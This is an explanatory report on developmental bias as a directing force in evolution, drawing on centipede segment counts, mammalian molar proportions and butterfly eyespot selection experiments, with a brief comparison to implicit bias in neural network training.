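# Developmental bias as a directing force in evolution and in neural network training

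## What constraint and bias mean, and how the two claims differ

Developmental bias is the tendency of development to produce some variants of an organism more often than others. A mutation in an organism's DNA alters the shape of the body only by altering how the embryo grows, and embryos respond to disturbance in some ways much more readily than in others. When evolutionary biologists took this up in the late 1970s and the 1980s, they mostly called it a constraint, something that keeps natural selection from reaching certain forms. Wallace Arthur, and later Tobias Uller and colleagues, argued that it also helps set the direction of evolution. Machine learning has a related problem, because a neural network can often fit its training data equally well in many ways, and the training procedure favours some of them.

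An organism's genotype is the DNA it carries, and its phenotype is its observable form and behaviour. Development connects the two. Starting from a fertilised egg, cells divide, move, stick together and signal to each other until they form a leg or a wing. A mutation that slows cell division in a limb bud will change the leg, but how it changes the leg depends on how legs grow. The genotype-phenotype map is the whole relation between genetic variants and the forms they lead to. Natural selection then acts on these forms, as some animals leave more offspring than others. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* (Salazar-Ciudad, 2021) argues that development determines which variants exist in each generation and selection determines which of them persist. If an environment favours limbs that are both long and thin, but limb buds cannot grow them, the population will end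 up with long limbs that are less thin, or thin limbs that are less long.

Selection alone could determine the direction of evolution only if variation were isotropic, meaning equally likely in every direction. Few biologists have explicitly claimed that it is, but models rely on this assumption. Cai, Melo and Des Marais, in *Disentangling variational bias*, cite Fisher's geometric model, a standard model of adaptation in which a mutation is equally likely to change the phenotype in any direction. Isotropy is also the usual baseline for measuring bias. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, define developmental bias as the degree to which variation departs from isotropy, though Salazar-Ciudad objects that nothing known about development gives a reason to expect isotropy.

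### The 1985 definition

The definition that many later authors adopted comes from *Developmental constraints and evolution*, a 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith and colleagues, including the developmental biologist Pere Alberch and the geneticist Russ Lande. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024) quotes its definition of developmental constraints as "biases on the production of variant phenotypes, or limitations ..." caused by the make-up or dynamics of the developmental system. This definition included bias from the start, so a form is constrained if it never appears, or if it appears once in a thousand births while another appears once in ten.

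Accounts differ on whether biologists in the 1980s saw developmental constraints only as limits. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller think that neither Alberch nor his co-authors on the 1985 paper did, that the later quarrel over "negative" and "positive" constraints was largely rhetorical, and that the term "developmental bias" caught on partly because "constraint" sounded negative. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (Stansfield and Parsons, 2024) says instead that researchers in the 1980s typically saw the rules of development as impeding selection, and began to see that the same rules could speed it up only around the turn of the millennium. Both sides can cite the 1985 paper, which says that constraints "undoubtedly play a significant role in evolution" but urges "extreme caution" in attributing evolutionary trends to them.

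"Constraint" has a second ambiguity, which has probably caused more trouble. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the word for limits on the power of selection, while Alberch used it for limits on which variants arise. If every variant arises in a population but each change that helps one organ harms another, the population is constrained in Gould and Lewontin's sense but not in Alberch's. The clearest usage for this report comes from Braendle, Baer and Félix (2010), *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*, which reserves "constraint" for the extreme case of forms that mutation cannot produce at all and treats bias as a milder, relative version of it.

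### How unequal supply changes the response to selection

How much the milder version matters depends on which way selection pushes, and a small calculation shows why. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as body size that many genes influence, has a standard equation for the response of several traits at once. It bears Lande's name, and Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, set out its parts:

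Δz̄ = **G**β

Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, has one number for each trait, which measures how steeply relative fitness rises as that trait increases while the others stay the same. The diagonal of the table **G** holds each trait's genetic variance, roughly how much individuals differ in that trait for heritable reasons. The other cells hold the covariances, which measure how much two traits rise and fall together.

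Limb length and limb width can be measured in units that give each a genetic variance of 1. If genes that lengthen a limb also tend to widen it, with a covariance of 0.8, the change in length equals the selection on length plus 0.8 times the selection on width. The change in width equals the selection on width plus 0.8 times the selection on length.

| Selection on (length, width) | Response with covariance 0.8 | Response with no covariance |
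|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): longer and wider | (1.8, 1.8) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1): longer and thinner | (0.2, −0.2) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0): longer only | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

The response to selection for bigger limbs all round is nearly twice what it would be if the traits varied independently, and the response to selection for long, thin limbs is a fifth of what it would be. **G** is the same in both rows, so whether it helps or hinders depends on what selection favours. In the bottom row, width increases by 0.8 although selection does not favour wider limbs, and the population moves at about 39 degrees to the direction of selection. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, which applies the equation to wild red deer, describes **G** as both scaling and deflecting the response.

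If the covariance is *r*, selection for long, thin limbs yields a response of (1 − *r*, −(1 − *r*)). At *r* = 0.99, the response is a hundredth of what it would be at *r* = 0. At *r* = 1, it is zero, because every variant that lengthens the limb widens it by the same amount, so there are no long, thin offspring for selection to favour. (With both variances at 1, the covariance equals the correlation, so 1 is its maximum.) A strict constraint is this limiting case. A weaker positive covariance slows the change, but the population can still evolve long, thin limbs given enough time, steady selection and a constant **G**.

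That last condition is a concern because, as Stansfield and Parsons note, selection and drift (chance changes in gene frequencies) alter **G**, so it has predictive power only from one generation to the next. **G** also reflects more than development. Cai and colleagues list mutation, selection, drift and migration among the things that shape it, so biologists who want to isolate development also measure the variation that comes from new mutations or from random developmental noise. The limb example illustrates the arithmetic of unequal supply, and a **G** measured in the wild is not by itself evidence about how embryos develop.

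Biologists have also done this calculation for real populations, computing the response once with the covariances and once without them, as in the table. *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations* covers six populations and reports that covariances speed up adaptation by a factor of around 1.5 in most of them. The factor is close to 3 in one population from West Virginia, the only estimate the paper identifies as clearly different from no effect. In *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*, the covariances reduce the predicted rate by 28% on average. These results are predictions from the equation, not observations of evolution, but they suggest that Kopp and Matuszewski are right to reject the common assumption that genetic correlations generally slow adaptation.

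### Two claims and four tests

Saying that development shapes evolution can mean two things. The constraint claim is that some outcomes cannot arise, or arise so rarely that this limits change. The direction claim is that outcomes arise at unequal rates, and that these rates help predict which outcome evolution reaches.

Fuqua and Vakirlis (2026), in *Emergence Biases in Molecular Evolution*, come close to arguing that the terms "drive" and "constraint" describe the same thing, since a drive toward one form is also a constraint against another. In their bacterial data, random DNA is about three times as likely as DNA from the *E. coli* genome to mutate into a promoter, a site where the cell starts to read a gene. One can equally well call this a bias toward promoters in the random DNA or a bias against them in the genome.

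But the two claims differ in more than sign. Suppose that two forms are equally fit, that mutation produces one of them nine times as often as the other, and that whichever arises first takes over. Nine populations in ten will end up with the common form. The direction claim is true here, even though nothing blocks the rare form, which one population in ten gets. Now suppose that a large population contains plenty of both forms from the start, and that the rarely produced one is fitter. Selection will spread it, so the production rates won't predict the outcome. Even Uller, who argues for a positive role for bias, still treats selection in *Developmental bias and evolution* as the process that retains some variants and removes others.

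Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and four kinds of observation help. The most direct comes from working against the bias, by breeding for the rare form over many generations to see whether it appears. If it does, the strict constraint claim is wrong for that form, but the direction claim survives, because evolution may still seldom reach a form that breeders can get with effort. If it does not appear, the constraint claim gains only limited support, because the experiment may have been too short or the population too small. Counting only adults can also give a wrong picture of which forms development supplies. *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution* points out that forms that prevent an embryo from completing its growth can play no part in later evolution. Such a form arises but dies before adulthood, so a count of adults would make it look like a form that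 development cannot make.

Rates of change bear on the weaker constraint claim, that variation is scarce. Rohner and Berger give the standard expectation that scarce variation slows evolution without stopping it, so its influence should fade over long periods. They also describe a way to test whether scarcity limits a trait. If a trait changes by chance alone, theory predicts that lineages diverge at twice the variance that mutation adds in each generation. If scarce variation limits the trait, the observed divergence should be close to that rate. If the trait has diverged far less, it had enough variation to diverge further, and something else, most likely selection, kept it from doing so.

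The direction claim depends above all on whether production frequencies predict outcomes, and testing this requires measuring production before selection acts. Alberch imagined letting a population breed at random for generations, with minimal selection, to see whether its forms would fill the space of possibilities or gather in a few clusters. Braendle and colleagues did something close to this with nematode worms. They took lines from four wild strains, two of *Caenorhabditis elegans* and two of *C. briggsae*, that had accumulated mutations for about 250 generations, and examined the six cells from which the worm's egg-laying organ can form. Some departures from the normal pattern were common, while others appeared rarely or never. The characters that mutation disturbed most easily were also the ones that had tended to change in evolution, as the direction claim predicts. This is not proof,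 because past selection may have made development robust where change does harm, which would explain both why certain variants are rarely produced and why other species lack them.

Either claim can be false even when the supply of variation is biased. Rohner (2025), in *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation*, measured the forelegs of dung beetles and found that random developmental noise predicted the genetic variation within populations well but did not constrain the leg's rapid evolution. To support the direction claim, the variation that development produces has to predict the direction in which lineages evolved, and predicting the variation they now hold is not enough.

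Finally, one can alter the generator, leave selection alone, and see whether the outcome changes. If a new form appears, the old generator was blocking it. If the same forms were already available and only their proportions change, and the outcomes change to match, the direction claim describes the case better. A classic study by Alberch and Emily Gale comes close to this design. During evolution, frogs have tended to lose the first toe, and salamanders the fourth and fifth. Alberch and Gale treated limb buds of both with a chemical that stops cell division. With fewer cells, the frogs mostly lost the first toe and the salamanders mostly lost toes from the other side. Frogs and salamanders form their toes in different orders, and Alberch and Gale concluded that the toes that form last are lost first.

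Frietson Galis and colleagues objected that digits disappear in evolution because the embryo destroys a rudiment that has already formed, and that the five-digit pattern persists because the genes that produce it have other effects. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller answer that this objection concerns why the number of digits is hard to change, whereas Alberch and Gale asked which digit is lost. That answer seems right, but frogs and salamanders differ in much besides the order in which their digits form, and Alberch and Gale did not test whether changing that order in a frog changes which digit is lost.

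### The machine-learning vocabulary

A controlled change of this kind is easy in machine learning, because a researcher can alter one part of the set-up and run everything again. A model is a formula that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula. The training error measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on the examples it learns from. Gradient descent starts from some initial setting of the parameters, works out which small change would reduce the error fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Often many settings fit the examples perfectly. If two parameters only have to add up to 2, for example, 1 and 1 give the same training error as 5 and −3. Implicit bias is a training procedure's preference for some of these solutions over others without any explicit penalty. It is a preference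 bias, which ranks solutions but leaves them all available, and so resembles the unequal production behind the direction claim. A restriction bias is closer to a strict constraint, because it rules out solutions that no setting of the parameters can express. One important difference from evolution is that mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism, while gradient descent computes every step from the error it is meant to reduce.

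## Centipede leg counts and Arthur's case for developmental drive

Centipedes of the order Geophilomorpha live in soil and have long bodies with many segments, most bearing a pair of legs. Species range from 27 to 191 pairs, but none has an even number of pairs. Wallace Arthur spent years studying this pattern, and in *Developmental bias*, an interview from around 2018, Arthur and Falkenberg discuss three possible explanations. Development may rule out even numbers, it may drive lineages toward odd ones, or natural selection may remove animals with even numbers. Arthur thinks the third makes little sense, and it is hard to disagree, because 50 pairs of legs would have to be a disadvantage in every kind of soil while 49 and 51 both work well.

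Leg number varies within species too. *Early embryonic determination of the sexual dimorphism in segment number* gives a range of 43 to 53 pairs for *Strigamia maritima* in Britain. Females usually have two more pairs than males, and in a few related species the sexes differ by as many as 16. Genes affect the number, and so, probably, does the temperature at which the embryo develops. So there is plenty of variation for selection to work on, some of it heritable, but it comes in steps of two. (The differences between the sexes may look like extra evidence for this, but any two odd numbers differ by an even number.)

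### Segments made in pairs

The usual explanation is that the embryo makes its segments two at a time. This gives an even number of segments, but the number of leg pairs is odd because the segment just behind the head has a pair of venom claws instead of walking legs. The genes active in these claws as they form show that they are modified walking legs. Counting the claw segment, a centipede with 49 pairs of legs has 50 of these segments, or 25 double units.

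This count leaves out the legless region behind the last pair of legs. *Population Genetic Structure of a Centipede Species* notes that biologists are unsure how many segments this region contains, though they think the number is the same in all geophilomorphs. Whether the whole trunk has an even number of segments therefore depends on which segments one counts, but the steps of two need explaining either way.

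Chipman, Arthur and Akam (2004), in *A double segment periodicity underlies segment generation in centipede development*, reasoned from centipedes' odd numbers of leg pairs that the embryo must pass through a stage with double-segment units. Earlier studies had found no trace of such a stage, but Chipman and colleagues found it in *S. maritima*, in the activity of two genes that mark the early steps of segment formation.

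Brena and Akam (2013) followed the process in more detail in *An analysis of segmentation dynamics throughout embryogenesis in the centipede Strigamia maritima*. Near the rear of the embryo, cells switch certain genes on and off in a repeating cycle. Each cycle leaves a stripe of gene activity, and a second stripe later appears between that one and the next, so one cycle produces two segments. The venom-claw segment and the first leg-bearing segment come from a single stripe that splits, as the pairing explanation requires. A new segment becomes visible every 3.2 hours, so a full cycle takes about six and a half hours.

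The cycling then stops at around the 39th leg-bearing segment. The last ten or so segments form one at a time and much more slowly, at about 1.6 a day instead of 7.5. Brena and Akam acknowledge that this undermines the pairing explanation, which Akam had helped to propose. If the cycles produce the venom-claw segment and 39 leg-bearing segments, which makes 20 pairs of segments, then adding ten single segments gives the animal 49 pairs of legs, and adding eleven gives it 50.

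Pairing can therefore keep out even numbers only if the number of single segments is fixed or varies only in twos. Brena and Akam suggest that it is fixed, and that all the variation within populations comes from the paired phase. They point to *Lithobius*, a centipede that seems to make all its trunk segments singly and belongs to a group in which every species has exactly 15 pairs of legs. Perhaps segments that form singly come in fixed numbers, and the long-bodied centipedes added a variable paired phase to a fixed body plan. This is plausible, and pairing would explain why the number of leg pairs changes in twos, but not why the fixed part never changes by one. Nor would it explain why *Lithobius* also has an odd number, since it apparently makes its segments without any pairing. Comparing embryos from *S. maritima* families with few and with many legs would be a fairly direct test, because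 the extra segments should all come from extra cycles if the proposal is right.

Arthur takes centipedes to be a case where development is "simply unable to produce certain variants". He contrasts this with internal selection, in which a variant arises but dies or does badly because its parts fit together poorly, whatever the environment. A plot of species against leg number cannot distinguish the two because it counts only adults. Deaths in the egg would be easy to miss, since geophilomorphs form all their leg-bearing segments before they hatch. A single confirmed abnormal individual with a complete set of legs and an even number of leg pairs would refute the strict constraint claim. But if such animals turned up once in a hundred thousand births, their rarity would still need a developmental explanation.

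### Arthur's argument

In *Developmental drive*, Arthur (2001) calls a change in a lineage's course of development "developmental reprogramming" and asks whether it has built-in biases. He calls a bias in favour of some kinds of change "drive" and a bias against others "constraint", and uses "developmental bias" to cover both. He argues on logical grounds that drive and constraint should both be common, and that development should rarely be equally likely to change in several directions.

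A mutation might make a leg longer or wider. The probabilities of any two such changes can be equal in only one way but unequal in endlessly many, and nothing obvious in the embryo would keep them equal. This reasoning seems right, but it doesn't establish much, because a ratio of 1.01 to 1 is also unequal and would hardly ever matter. Arthur thinks that even neo-Darwinians, the biologists who give selection the leading role, mostly accept that drive and constraint are common but dispute that these biases powerfully influence the direction of evolution. Settling that dispute requires knowing how large the biases are and how they interact with selection.

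Arthur argues that development and selection together give evolution its direction. In the conference abstract *Beyond constraints and spandrels*, Arthur distinguishes "hard" and "soft" versions of both selectionism and the opposing view, which emphasises constraint. The hard versions are incompatible because one credits selection with everything and the other credits constraint with almost everything. The soft versions fit together well, since when selection favours two changes equally, a lineage can tend toward the one that arises more often.

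In *The effect of development on the direction of evolution*, Arthur (2004) asks whether selection can overcome a bias and whether it will. The second question matters because wild populations may seldom reach a form that breeders can produce. Arthur also asks how far quantitative genetics already includes bias. It must to some extent, since the covariances in Lande's equation already included part of what Arthur wants, though without the word "bias" or an account of how embryos produce those covariances.

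Arthur made his strongest claim in the book *Biased Embryos and Evolution* (2004). Richard Dawkins had described later work as footnotes to Darwin and Wallace's solution. Arthur replied that Darwin and Wallace had largely solved the external side of evolution, and that the internal side was "an equal partner rather than a bit-part player". He returned to this passage with Falkenberg some fourteen years later and stood by it. The claim is hard to assess because calling two causes equal requires some measure of what each contributes. In his conference abstract, Arthur names quantifying biased variation in natural populations as a major challenge ahead, along with the shape of adaptive landscapes (how fitness changes from one form to another).

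### Gould's positive sense of "constraint"

Gould also thought that biologists neglected the positive side of development's influence, but he wanted to use the word "constraint" for both the positive and negative sides. The familiar, negative sense was a limit on selection. In the positive sense, he wrote in *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), constraints are "promoters, suppliers, and causes of evolutionary direction and change". He complained in the same book that orthodox Darwinians accepted the negative sense much more readily. He argued that the word had always had both meanings, since people once said "I feel constrained to speak" when they felt compelled to.

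Gould's general definition covers both senses. He defines a constraint as any source of change or restriction on change that lies outside the causes recognised by a favoured theory. The theory he had in mind was the modern synthesis, the mid-twentieth-century combination of genetics and Darwinism in which selection gives evolution its direction. In Gould's account of the positive sense, Salazar-Ciudad also finds the idea that a constraint has side effects that are useless when they first appear and may become useful later.

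Arthur rejected this usage partly because the positive meaning of "constrained" had died out perhaps two centuries ago and was unlikely to come back. He also had a tactical reason. "Natural selection" sounds positive, so anyone who argues for the importance of "developmental constraint" starts the debate at a disadvantage. Arthur compares this to Thomas Henry Huxley, who felt at a disadvantage against both believers and atheists until he coined "agnosticism" for his own view.

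The first reason is a fair point about English and the second may well be good advice, but neither is about embryos, and renaming a bias changes no predictions. Gould's definition has a different weakness, because it makes what counts as a constraint depend on which theory is in favour. If biologists come to accept development as an ordinary cause of evolutionary direction, it stops being a constraint, even though development itself has not changed. Gould knew that the word could mislead and considered replacing it, but kept it.

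### A bar on even numbers and a drive into odd ones

Drive and constraint lead to the same predictions about centipede leg counts. Every count is either odd or even, so making one kind less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount. Arthur, who coined the term "drive", accepts this, saying "it's the same". If drive is more than another name for constraint, the two should lead to different predictions in other cases.

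A drive that did more than rule out even numbers would have to influence which odd number a lineage reaches. If centipedes with 49 pairs of legs more often had offspring with 51 than with 47, for example, that would be a bias toward longer bodies, and lineages should tend to gain legs over time if selection favored neither direction. The rule against even numbers does not help predict where between 27 and 191 a species will end up, or whether its descendants will have more legs or fewer.

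The rule also does the animals little harm. If 50 pairs would be ideal in some habitat, a lineage can still evolve 49 or 51. The bias is apparently as strong as a bias can be, since half of all numbers never appear, yet it hardly limits what selection can do with body length and favors neither longer nor shorter bodies. This weakens any argument that a bias is important because it is strong. The constraint claim fits better, because the pattern predicts nothing beyond the absence of even numbers.

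Arthur originally thought of drive as the opposite of constraint, but he later told Falkenberg that he no longer found it so straightforward. He suggested that studying what happens during development might lead to better terms. In the meantime, he wanted biologists to stop sorting forms into the possible and the impossible, because some possible forms arise more often than others, and this can do a lot to shape evolution. This view is close to the direction claim, and it makes his case depend less on centipedes and more on examples where several outcomes are available and development favours some of them.

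### Molar teeth

Arthur and Falkenberg discuss one such example, the molars of mammals. Falkenberg suggested that molar development seems to steer evolution in some directions as well as blocking others. Most of the evidence comes from the inhibitory cascade model, which Kathryn Kavanagh, Alistair Evans and Jukka Jernvall proposed in 2007.

Molars develop one after another from front to back. *Testing the inhibitory cascade model in Mesozoic and Cenozoic mammaliaforms* describes the experiments behind the model. Kavanagh and colleagues removed the lower molar buds of rodents and watched them develop. The rear molars were delayed, but their growth recovered when the researchers cut the rear buds free early. They concluded that the size of each new molar depends on the balance between inhibition from the tooth in front and stimulation from the surrounding tissue, and that this effect accumulates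 along the row.

*Variation in Molar Size and Proportions in the Hominid Lineage* gives the formula:

Y = 1 + [(a − i)/i](X − 1)

X is the position of the molar (1, 2 or 3) and Y is its area relative to the first molar. The strength of activation is *a* and that of inhibition is *i*. The first molar therefore has a relative area of 1, the second *a*/*i*, and the third 2*a*/*i* − 1. If activation is 0.8 times as strong as inhibition, the areas are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. If the ratio falls to 0.5, the third molar has an area of zero, so the animal should not have one.

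Plotting the relative size of the third molar against that of the second should therefore give a straight line with a slope of 2 and an intercept of −1. The second molar should also make up a third of the total area, as it does in the example (0.8 of 2.4). These two predictions are equivalent, because both mean that the second molar is midway in size between its neighbours.

This rule is much more informative than the one for centipedes. If selection shrinks the second molar by a tenth of the first molar's area, the third should shrink by two tenths, even without selection on the third molar itself, whereas the centipede rule gives no such figure. Still, the contrast with constraint is less sharp than Falkenberg's question suggests. If the model were exact, one could describe the same line as a path along which teeth evolve or as a ban on every combination of sizes off it. The first description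 is more convenient because the line is a tiny part of the space of possible sizes. The line also does not determine which way a lineage will move along it. A shift in diet might favour larger rear molars in one group and smaller ones in another, and the model would fit both.

Real teeth follow the rule only in part. Carter and Worthington (2016), in *The evolution of anthropoid molar proportions*, tested it on 100 species of monkeys and apes. In 56% of them, the average proportions fell in regions consistent with the model. The third molar varied more in size than the other two, as expected if changes accumulate along the row, but some other predictions failed. The 56% result gives the model some support, but how much depends on how large the permitted regions are.

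Variation within species is a more serious problem. Vitek, Roseman and Bloch (2020), in *Mammal Molar Size Ratios and the Inhibitory Cascade at the Intraspecific Scale*, note that the model had explained experiments on single tooth rows and differences between species, but had so far failed to explain how individuals of one species differ. If development directs evolution, it has to bias the variation among individuals before selection can sort that variation into differences between species. If individuals do not vary along the predicted line, the model's fit to differences between species could have another cause, such as selection for rows of teeth that work well together. Differences within a species may also be too small, compared with other sources of variation, for the pattern to show.

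Teeth also seem to have evolved against their developmental bias. In *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) note that mutations and experimental interference with tooth development more often produce simpler teeth than more complex ones. Yet other researchers have suggested that teeth became more complex in most groups of mammals. Dingle and colleagues conclude that the demands of diet and of fitting upper and lower teeth together often outweigh the bias in the long run. They expect evolution to go faster when it follows the bias and perhaps slower when it goes against it, and there is some evidence that complex molars took unusually long to evolve.

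### Whether there is anything to be biased against

Salazar-Ciudad thinks that "constraint", "bias" and "drive" all rest on the same mistake. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it departs systematically from the true value. A developmental bias should likewise be a departure from some expected distribution of forms, and he finds only one candidate in the literature, isotropic variation. He argues that no developmental process could produce such variation, so it cannot serve as the expected distribution.

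He supports this with a simulated embryo, a flat sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal that weakens with distance. The other cells respond by contracting at the top, more strongly where there is more signal, and the sheet folds. Mutations that change the strength of these interactions can only make the whole sheet curve more or less, or change how quickly the curvature fades away from the edge. A sheet that curves more strongly at a distance from the edge would require a substantially different network of genes and signals, and thus many rare mutations. Every direction of variation depends on an arrangement of cells that can produce it. An embryo that could vary in all directions would need an absurdly complicated mechanism, and Salazar-Ciudad thinks it is wrong to speak as if ordinary embryos had started with that ability and lost it.

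The objection also applies to Arthur's "drive", because positive and negative both presuppose a zero. Salazar-Ciudad prefers to speak of a mechanism's variational properties, the set of forms it produces when mutations change the strength of its interactions or when the environment changes, or simply of "development". He approves of David Raup's work on mollusc shells. Raup used a simple model of shell growth to work out which shells were possible, then asked why some of them do not exist. Since the model can produce the missing shells, Raup had no reason to attribute their absence to development.

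The centipedes illustrate the objection. The absence of even numbers looks like a gap only if one counts pairs of legs. If one counts double units, 49 pairs of legs and the venom claws make 25 units, 51 pairs make 26, and the range runs from 14 to 96, including both odd and even numbers. An embryo that builds in double units could not have produced 50 pairs in the first place, so it makes no sense to say it was barred from doing so.

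But biologists learned about the double units because of the gap. Chipman and colleagues looked for a paired stage because the missing even numbers suggested one, even though studies of embryos had not found one. A naive baseline can therefore help researchers decide where to look even if it is wrong about development. Salazar-Ciudad does not really deny this, since he credits the idea of constraint with having persuaded many biologists that development matters. But he thinks the idea has served its purpose, and that the useful question now is how different kinds of development lead to different kinds of variation.

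Dingle and colleagues reply more directly. They grant that he has a valid point, especially about development, but keep the word "bias" and define it differently. By their definition, the map from genes to forms is biased if equally likely random mutations produce forms that are not equally likely. The baseline is now a distribution of mutations, so nobody has to believe that an embryo could vary in every direction. Braendle and colleagues had already measured bias relative to random mutation in 2010. Dingle and colleagues admit that real mutations are not equally likely, but they doubt that this would drastically change the overall patterns in their models.

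This reply addresses the charge that bias presupposes an impossible embryo, but it does not settle what counts as one form. Whether the outcomes are "equally likely" still depends on whether one lists them as leg counts or as double units. The direction claim does not need such a list. It needs only a comparison of the rates at which mutation produces two or more specified forms with what evolution did. Salazar-Ciudad's objection does not apply to it, whether or not one calls the inequality in rates a bias.

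## Butterfly eyespots: selecting against the usual pattern

Paul Brakefield's group bred against developmental bias in *Bicyclus anynana*, a small brown African butterfly with eyespots along the edges of its wings. Each spot has a white centre, a black disc and a gold outer ring. Spots on the same wing tend to match in size and in colour composition, the relative amounts of black and gold. The group tried to break both kinds of match by selection, but succeeded only with size.

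### How an eyespot forms

An eyespot forms in the young pupa around a small group of cells called the focus. In the usual model, the focus releases a signal that spreads through the surrounding wing and weakens with distance. Cells that receive a strong signal make black scales, and cells further out make gold ones. Beyond those, the signal is too weak to have any effect, so the wing stays brown. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) write in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* that the signal largely determines the spot's size, while the thresholds at which wing cells switch colour determine its composition.

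Suppose that the signal halves with each step away from the focus, and that cells turn black at a level of 2 or more and gold between 1 and 2. A focus with a strength of 8 will produce a black disc two steps in radius, with gold out to three. Doubling the strength to 16 enlarges the whole spot, with black out to three steps and gold out to four. If the strength stays at 8 but the black threshold rises to 4, the black disc shrinks to one step and the gold still ends at three. A mutation that strengthens one focus can therefore enlarge a single spot, but if all the cells on the wing share the same thresholds, a mutation that raises the black threshold makes every spot more gold.

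(In this example the gold ring is one step wide in both the small spot and the big one, so it takes up less of the big one. Allen and colleagues therefore measured how black a spot was for its size, and chose two spots that started out similar in size.)

Biologists have identified some of the genes involved. Banerjee and Monteiro (2025), in *Shared regulatory networks link vein positioning and eyespot ring formation in butterflies*, think the signal is probably Dpp, a small protein. Its gene is active in the focus, and more active in butterflies that will have large spots. When they disabled *Optix*, a gene active in the outer ring, some orange scales turned out brown. When they disabled *spalt*, which is active in the black disc, orange scales appeared inside the disc. The model may still be too simple. *Dynamic Physical Distortions of Butterfly Pupal Wings* (2026) points out that simple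 gradients cannot explain the full diversity of eyespots or several experimental results, and considers physical distortion of the wing as a possible signal. The explanation below works for any signal that varies from spot to spot, as long as the response to it is the same in every spot.

All the spots develop through similar patterns of gene activity, which helps explain why they vary together. In earlier experiments, selection on the size or colour of one spot had changed all of them, even those on other wing surfaces.

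### The two experiments

Beldade, Koops and Brakefield published the size experiment, which used the front and rear spots on the upper side of the forewing, in 2002. Allen and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on the colours of the fourth and sixth spots on the underside of the hindwing, and compared the results. Both experiments started from the same laboratory stock, which was more than 100 generations old.

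Some lines were bred to change both spots in the same direction, such as both larger or both blacker. Others were bred to change them in opposite directions, with one spot larger and the other smaller, or one blacker and the other more golden. Each experiment had two lines for each of four directions, plus unselected controls. In a typical generation, the researchers measured 170 to 210 females per line, picked the 35 to 40 most extreme, and put them with about 50 randomly chosen males. They did this for ten generations.

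Nothing in the starting populations suggested that colour would be harder than size. The correlation between the two spots was 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour, and for each trait, many butterflies had spots that did not match well.

Selection in the same direction shifted colour by about 2 to 3 standard deviations and size by about 4 to 6, well outside the original range. Selection in opposite directions quickly produced combinations of large and small spots that the starting population had not contained, but it produced no new combinations of colour. The table gives the change in each spot per unit of selection, measured as how far the chosen parents differed from the average, added up over the generations.

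| Trait | Both spots the same way | Spots in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Colour composition | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

On average, the sizes of two spots moved apart 96% as fast as they moved together. For colour the figure was 17%.

The two experiments used different wings, which weakens the comparison. But in the lines bred for mismatched spot sizes on the forewing, the fourth and sixth hindwing spots also diverged in size by about 2 standard deviations, although nobody had selected on them. So these two spots can change size independently, and the difficulty seems to be specific to colour.

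Arthur told Falkenberg he found it fascinating that selection could override the bias in size but not the bias in colour. "Override" may be too strong for the size result, since selection met so little resistance. The size experiment refutes an absolute constraint, because butterflies with one large and one small spot are clearly possible, but it does not refute a bias, because matched spots were still more common before selection began.

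### Why colour did not respond

Allen and colleagues suggest that the wing controls its signals spot by spot but sets its colour thresholds over a wide area. Single eyespots can appear or disappear without affecting their neighbours, which fits separate control of the signals. To test whether the thresholds are shared, they pierced the pupal forewings of the all-black and all-gold lines four generations after selection had ended. They made the injury between the two natural spots, where it causes the surrounding tissue to form an extra eyespot. The extra spots were blacker in the black lines and more golden in the gold lines, although selection had acted on the hindwing and this part of the forewing normally has no spot. The thresholds had evidently changed across much of the butterfly. This is what one would expect if they were shared, though it does not prove that they could not change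 in one place only.

Allen and colleagues also argue that correlations alone could not have predicted the difference. By comparing half-siblings, they estimated the genetic correlation between the two spots at 0.68 for colour and 0.58 for size, which are close enough to suggest similar responses. This argument is weaker than it looks. If the two spots are equally variable, Lande's equation gives the rate at which they move apart, as a fraction of the rate at which they move together, as

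(1 − *r*G)(1 + *r*P) / [(1 + *r*G)(1 − *r*P)]

where *r*G is the genetic correlation and *r*P is the correlation between the spots as measured on the wings. The estimates give 0.84 for size and 0.47 for colour, so the equation already predicts that colour will be harder to separate. The observed 0.17 would require a genetic correlation of about 0.87. Since the estimate of 0.68 has a standard error of 0.15, that is quite possible.

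All of this is consistent with a shared threshold, which would itself push the genetic correlation towards 1. The mismatched colours of some butterflies in the starting population would then mostly be due to accidents of growth that their offspring did not inherit, as Allen and colleagues suggest. But it also means that ordinary quantitative genetics, with a better estimate of one correlation, might have predicted both results without any knowledge of how eyespots form.

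The colour experiment is good evidence that a lack of heritable variation limits how readily the colours of two spots can diverge, but it is poor evidence that mismatched colours are impossible. Ten generations of selection from 40 mothers mostly sorts the genetic variants that a population already has. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the stock may by chance have contained rare variants that separate the sizes of two spots and none that separate their colours. They also mention past selection as a possible cause. Selection for generally large or generally small spots could have created a correlation between genes that act on separate spots, and such a correlation breaks down quickly once selection reverses. Some of the measured rates of colour divergence were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the others were small and positive. If those rates are real and had held steady,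 the colours would have needed sixty generations or more to move as far in opposite directions as they had moved in the same direction in ten.

### Related species

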